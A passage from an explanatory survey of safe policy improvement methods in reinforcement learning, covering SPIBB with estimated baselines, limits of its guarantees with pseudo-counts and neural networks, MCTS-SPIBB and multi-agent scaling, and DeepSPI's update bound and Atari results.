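Simão and colleagues ran the helicopter task without giving the algorithms the baseline's action probabilities. Instead, they estimated these probabilities from the log in two ways. They trained a neural network to predict the baseline's actions, and they separately divided each action's pseudo-count by the total for all actions in that state.

This experiment used 1,000 separate logs for each algorithm, so it tests safety better than 15 runs on each of 20 logs. "Better" is the share of learned policies that scored above the true baseline's mean of 2.27.

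| Method | Baseline used | Mean, 3,000 transitions | Better, 3,000 | Mean, 10,000 transitions | Better, 10,000 | 1%-quantile, 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIBB | true | 2.85 | 93% | 3.34 | 99% | 2.39 |
| SPIBB | neural clone | 2.29 | 58% | 2.97 | 97% | 2.15 |
| SPIBB | count clone | 2.23 | 51% | 2.75 | 93% | 1.75 |
| Soft-SPIBB | true | 2.99 | 99% | 3.54 | 100% | 2.82 |
| Soft-SPIBB | neural clone | 2.48 | 76% | 3.30 | 99.6% | 2.47 |
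| Soft-SPIBB | count clone | 2.66 | 79% | 3.45 | 98% | 2.09 |
| RaMDP | none | 0.37 | 1% | 3.16 | 88% | 0.23 |
| DQN | none | −0.77 | 0.1% | 0.25 | 8% | −1.00 |

With 10,000 transitions, both methods performed somewhat worse with a cloned baseline than with the true one, but they were still fairly reliable. With 3,000, SPIBB with a clone did only about as well as the true baseline on average, and its policy was worse than the baseline about half the time. Soft-SPIBB still gave a moderate improvement.

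The clones themselves performed poorly. At 10,000 transitions, the neural clone had a mean of 1.88. The count clone had a mean of only 1.26, probably because it blends the baseline's choices in neighbouring states. Soft-SPIBB still had a higher mean with the count clone than with the neural clone, but its worst runs were worse with the count clone. Simão and colleagues conclude that Soft-SPIBB is less sensitive to errors in the baseline.

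### Why the guarantee does not carry over

Nadjahi and colleagues acknowledge that their methods have no safety guarantee with neural networks. The original bound becomes infinite when there are infinitely many states. Replacing counts with pseudo-counts causes another problem. SPIBB's proof relies on repeated trials of the same action in the same state, but pseudo-counts also draw on similar states, which can have very different outcomes.

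In the helicopter task, for example, one step of forward thrust at a velocity of 0.85 raises the velocity to about 0.95, and noise pushes it over the limit about 16% of the time. At a velocity of 0.95, the same thrust melts the motor about 84% of the time. The two states are 0.1 apart, so each trial at 0.85 counts as 0.9 of a trial at 0.95, or as 0.5 under the narrower formula. A state-action pair can therefore pass the threshold because of trials at nearby states that lead to the wrong conclusion about it.

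The network adds errors of its own. A table stores each value separately, but a network shares its weights across all states, so training on one state changes the estimates for others. The value estimates can therefore be wrong even for actions that appear often in the data.

Simão and colleagues call the lack of good uncertainty estimates the main limitation of SPIBB methods. Researchers have developed pseudo-counts for images, mainly to help agents explore, but Simão and colleagues found these methods not robust enough for SPIBB. An exploring agent that mistakes an unfamiliar state for a familiar one misses a chance to learn, but SPIBB may act on a worthless estimate if it makes the same mistake. Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2022) addressed this problem with deep SPIBB, which uses learned uncertainty estimates instead of counts. Learned estimates can be applied to larger problems, but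 the theorem still doesn't apply.

### Searching only from the current state

Some problems have a finite number of states, but too many for policy iteration, which computes a policy for all of them. *Scalable Safe Policy Improvement via Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Castellini, Bianchi and colleagues, 2023) computes the policy only for states the agent reaches.

Their algorithm, MCTS-SPIBB, uses Monte Carlo tree search, a planning method familiar from programs that play Go. Before each decision, it simulates many possible futures in the estimated model M̂, starting from the current state. In each simulated state, it does the following:

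1. Add up the baseline probabilities of the rare actions, and choose a rare action with that total probability.
2. If the choice falls on the rare actions, pick one in proportion to its baseline probability.
3. Otherwise, pick the well-observed action with the highest value of Q(s,a) + 2C·√(ln n(s)/n(s,a)).

Here Q(s,a) is the average return in the simulations so far, n(s) and n(s,a) count simulated visits (not visits in the log), and C is a positive constant. The square-root term is larger for actions that the search has seldom tried, which helps keep the search from settling on one action too early.

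In the earlier four-action state, actions 1 and 4 are rare, with baseline probabilities of 0.1 and 0.2. Out of 1,000 simulations, about 100 would start with action 1 and 200 with action 4. The other 700 would start with action 2 or 3, and increasingly with action 3 as its higher value became clear. The agent then draws its real action with probabilities of 0.1, 0, 0.7 and 0.2 for actions 1 to 4, as under Π_b-SPIBB, and repeats the search in the next state.

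Castellini and colleagues prove that the method's policy converges to SPIBB's as the number of simulations grows. The computation needed for each decision depends on the number of simulations, not on the number of states. In tests on a gridworld, the Wet Chicken river and SysAdmin (a standard benchmark about maintaining a computer network), the method could handle much larger problems than SPIBB.

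The search reduces the computation needed but not the data. It still requires a finite set of states, exact counts and an estimated model. With a limited number of simulations, it may pick the wrong action among those that are well observed, so SPIBB's guarantee applies to the search only as the number of simulations goes to infinity.

*Scalable Safe Policy Improvement for Factored Multi-Agent MDPs* (Bianchi, Zorzi and colleagues, 2024) extends the search to teams of agents, where the number of joint actions also grows exponentially. Ten agents with four actions each have more than a million joint actions. The method relies on the transition model and the value function breaking down into smaller parts. *Scaling Safe Policy Improvement* (Bianchi, Castellini and colleagues) adds SDP-SPIBB, which makes SPIBB's dynamic programming more scalable instead of replacing it with a search. Both algorithms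 scaled much better than the original SPIBB across four benchmarks.

### DeepSPI and learning while acting

*Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) applies safe policy improvement to online learning, where an agent keeps collecting data with its latest policy. The agent learns a world model, a neural network that predicts rewards and future states. An encoder compresses each observation, such as a game screen, into a smaller representation, which the model uses to make its predictions.

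They describe two ways an update can go wrong. In the first, which also occurs in Basic RL, the new policy exploits the model's errors in places with little data. In the second, the encoder merges two states because the agent currently behaves the same way in both. If the agent then discovers an action that is excellent in one state, it will also take that action in the other, where that action may be disastrous.

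DeepSPI's theory limits how far each update can change the policy, which guards against both. For every action in every state, the ratio of the new probability to the old one must stay between 2 − C and C, where C is a constant between 1 and 2. With C = 1.2, no probability can rise or fall by more than 20% of its old value.

The four-action state shows how DeepSPI differs from SPIBB. Starting from probabilities of 0.1, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, the best allowed update with C = 1.2 gives 0.08, 0.32, 0.36 and 0.24. Action 4 gains probability even though there is little data on it, while Π_b-SPIBB would keep it at 0.2. Action 3 rises only to 0.36, while Π_b-SPIBB would raise it to 0.7 at once. DeepSPI uses no counts or threshold, so it applies the same limit to rare and well-observed actions.

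The improvement theorem has the same form as SPIBB's. The true gain is at least the gain predicted by the world model minus

ζ = T · (L_R/γ + K·L_P) · ( 1/(1/D − γ) + 1/(1−γ) ).

T is the average length of a run under the current policy, L_R and L_P are the model's average errors in predicting rewards and transitions, K depends on how smoothly values vary across the representation, and D is the largest probability ratio in the update. The errors are averaged over the situations the current policy encounters, so the model can be wrong about situations the agent almost never visits. SPIBB's proof instead requires a small error at every well-observed state-action pair.

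The theorem requires D to be below 1/γ, so an update can raise a probability by at most about 5% when γ = 0.95 and about 1% when γ = 0.99. The bound is also loose. Suppose γ = 0.95, D = 1.02, runs last 100 steps on average, and the model predicts transitions perfectly but its reward predictions are off by 0.01 on average. Then ζ is about 56. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, the expected returns of two policies can differ by at most 40, so the guarantee doesn't rule out any possible loss in performance.

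SPIBB compares its result with one fixed baseline, whereas DeepSPI compares each policy with the one before it. Many small updates can take the DeepSPI agent far from its original policy. That makes sense if the agent collects new data after each update, which an analyst with only a fixed log can't do. Delgrange and colleagues consider SPIBB impractical for large problems because it requires so many observations.

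The practical algorithm removes the incentive to push a ratio outside the allowed range, as Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) does, but doesn't strictly enforce the limit. It also subtracts the world model's prediction errors from each action's estimated advantage, so that changes to the encoder can't easily push the policy out of range. PPO implementations commonly allow ratios of 1.1 or 1.2, well above the theorem's limit for γ = 0.99.

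In a small maze built to cause the encoder problem, PPO merged two cells that required different actions and earned a return of about 4.8, while DeepSPI kept them separate and earned about 8. The main test used 57 Atari games. To make them less predictable, each game started after a random delay and repeated the previous action 30% of the time. DeepSPI scored higher overall than PPO and than DeepMDP, which trains a similar world model but doesn't limit how the model's errors change the policy. DeepSPI's model also predicted transitions more accurately than DeepMDP's.

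These are average scores across games, and they don't show how often an update made the policy worse. They also give little evidence about improving a policy inside a learned model, since DeepSPI estimates each action's advantage from real play. A variant called DreamSPI learned its policy from simulated play in the world model. It made progress in several games, but its median score was below those of PPO and DeepMDP.
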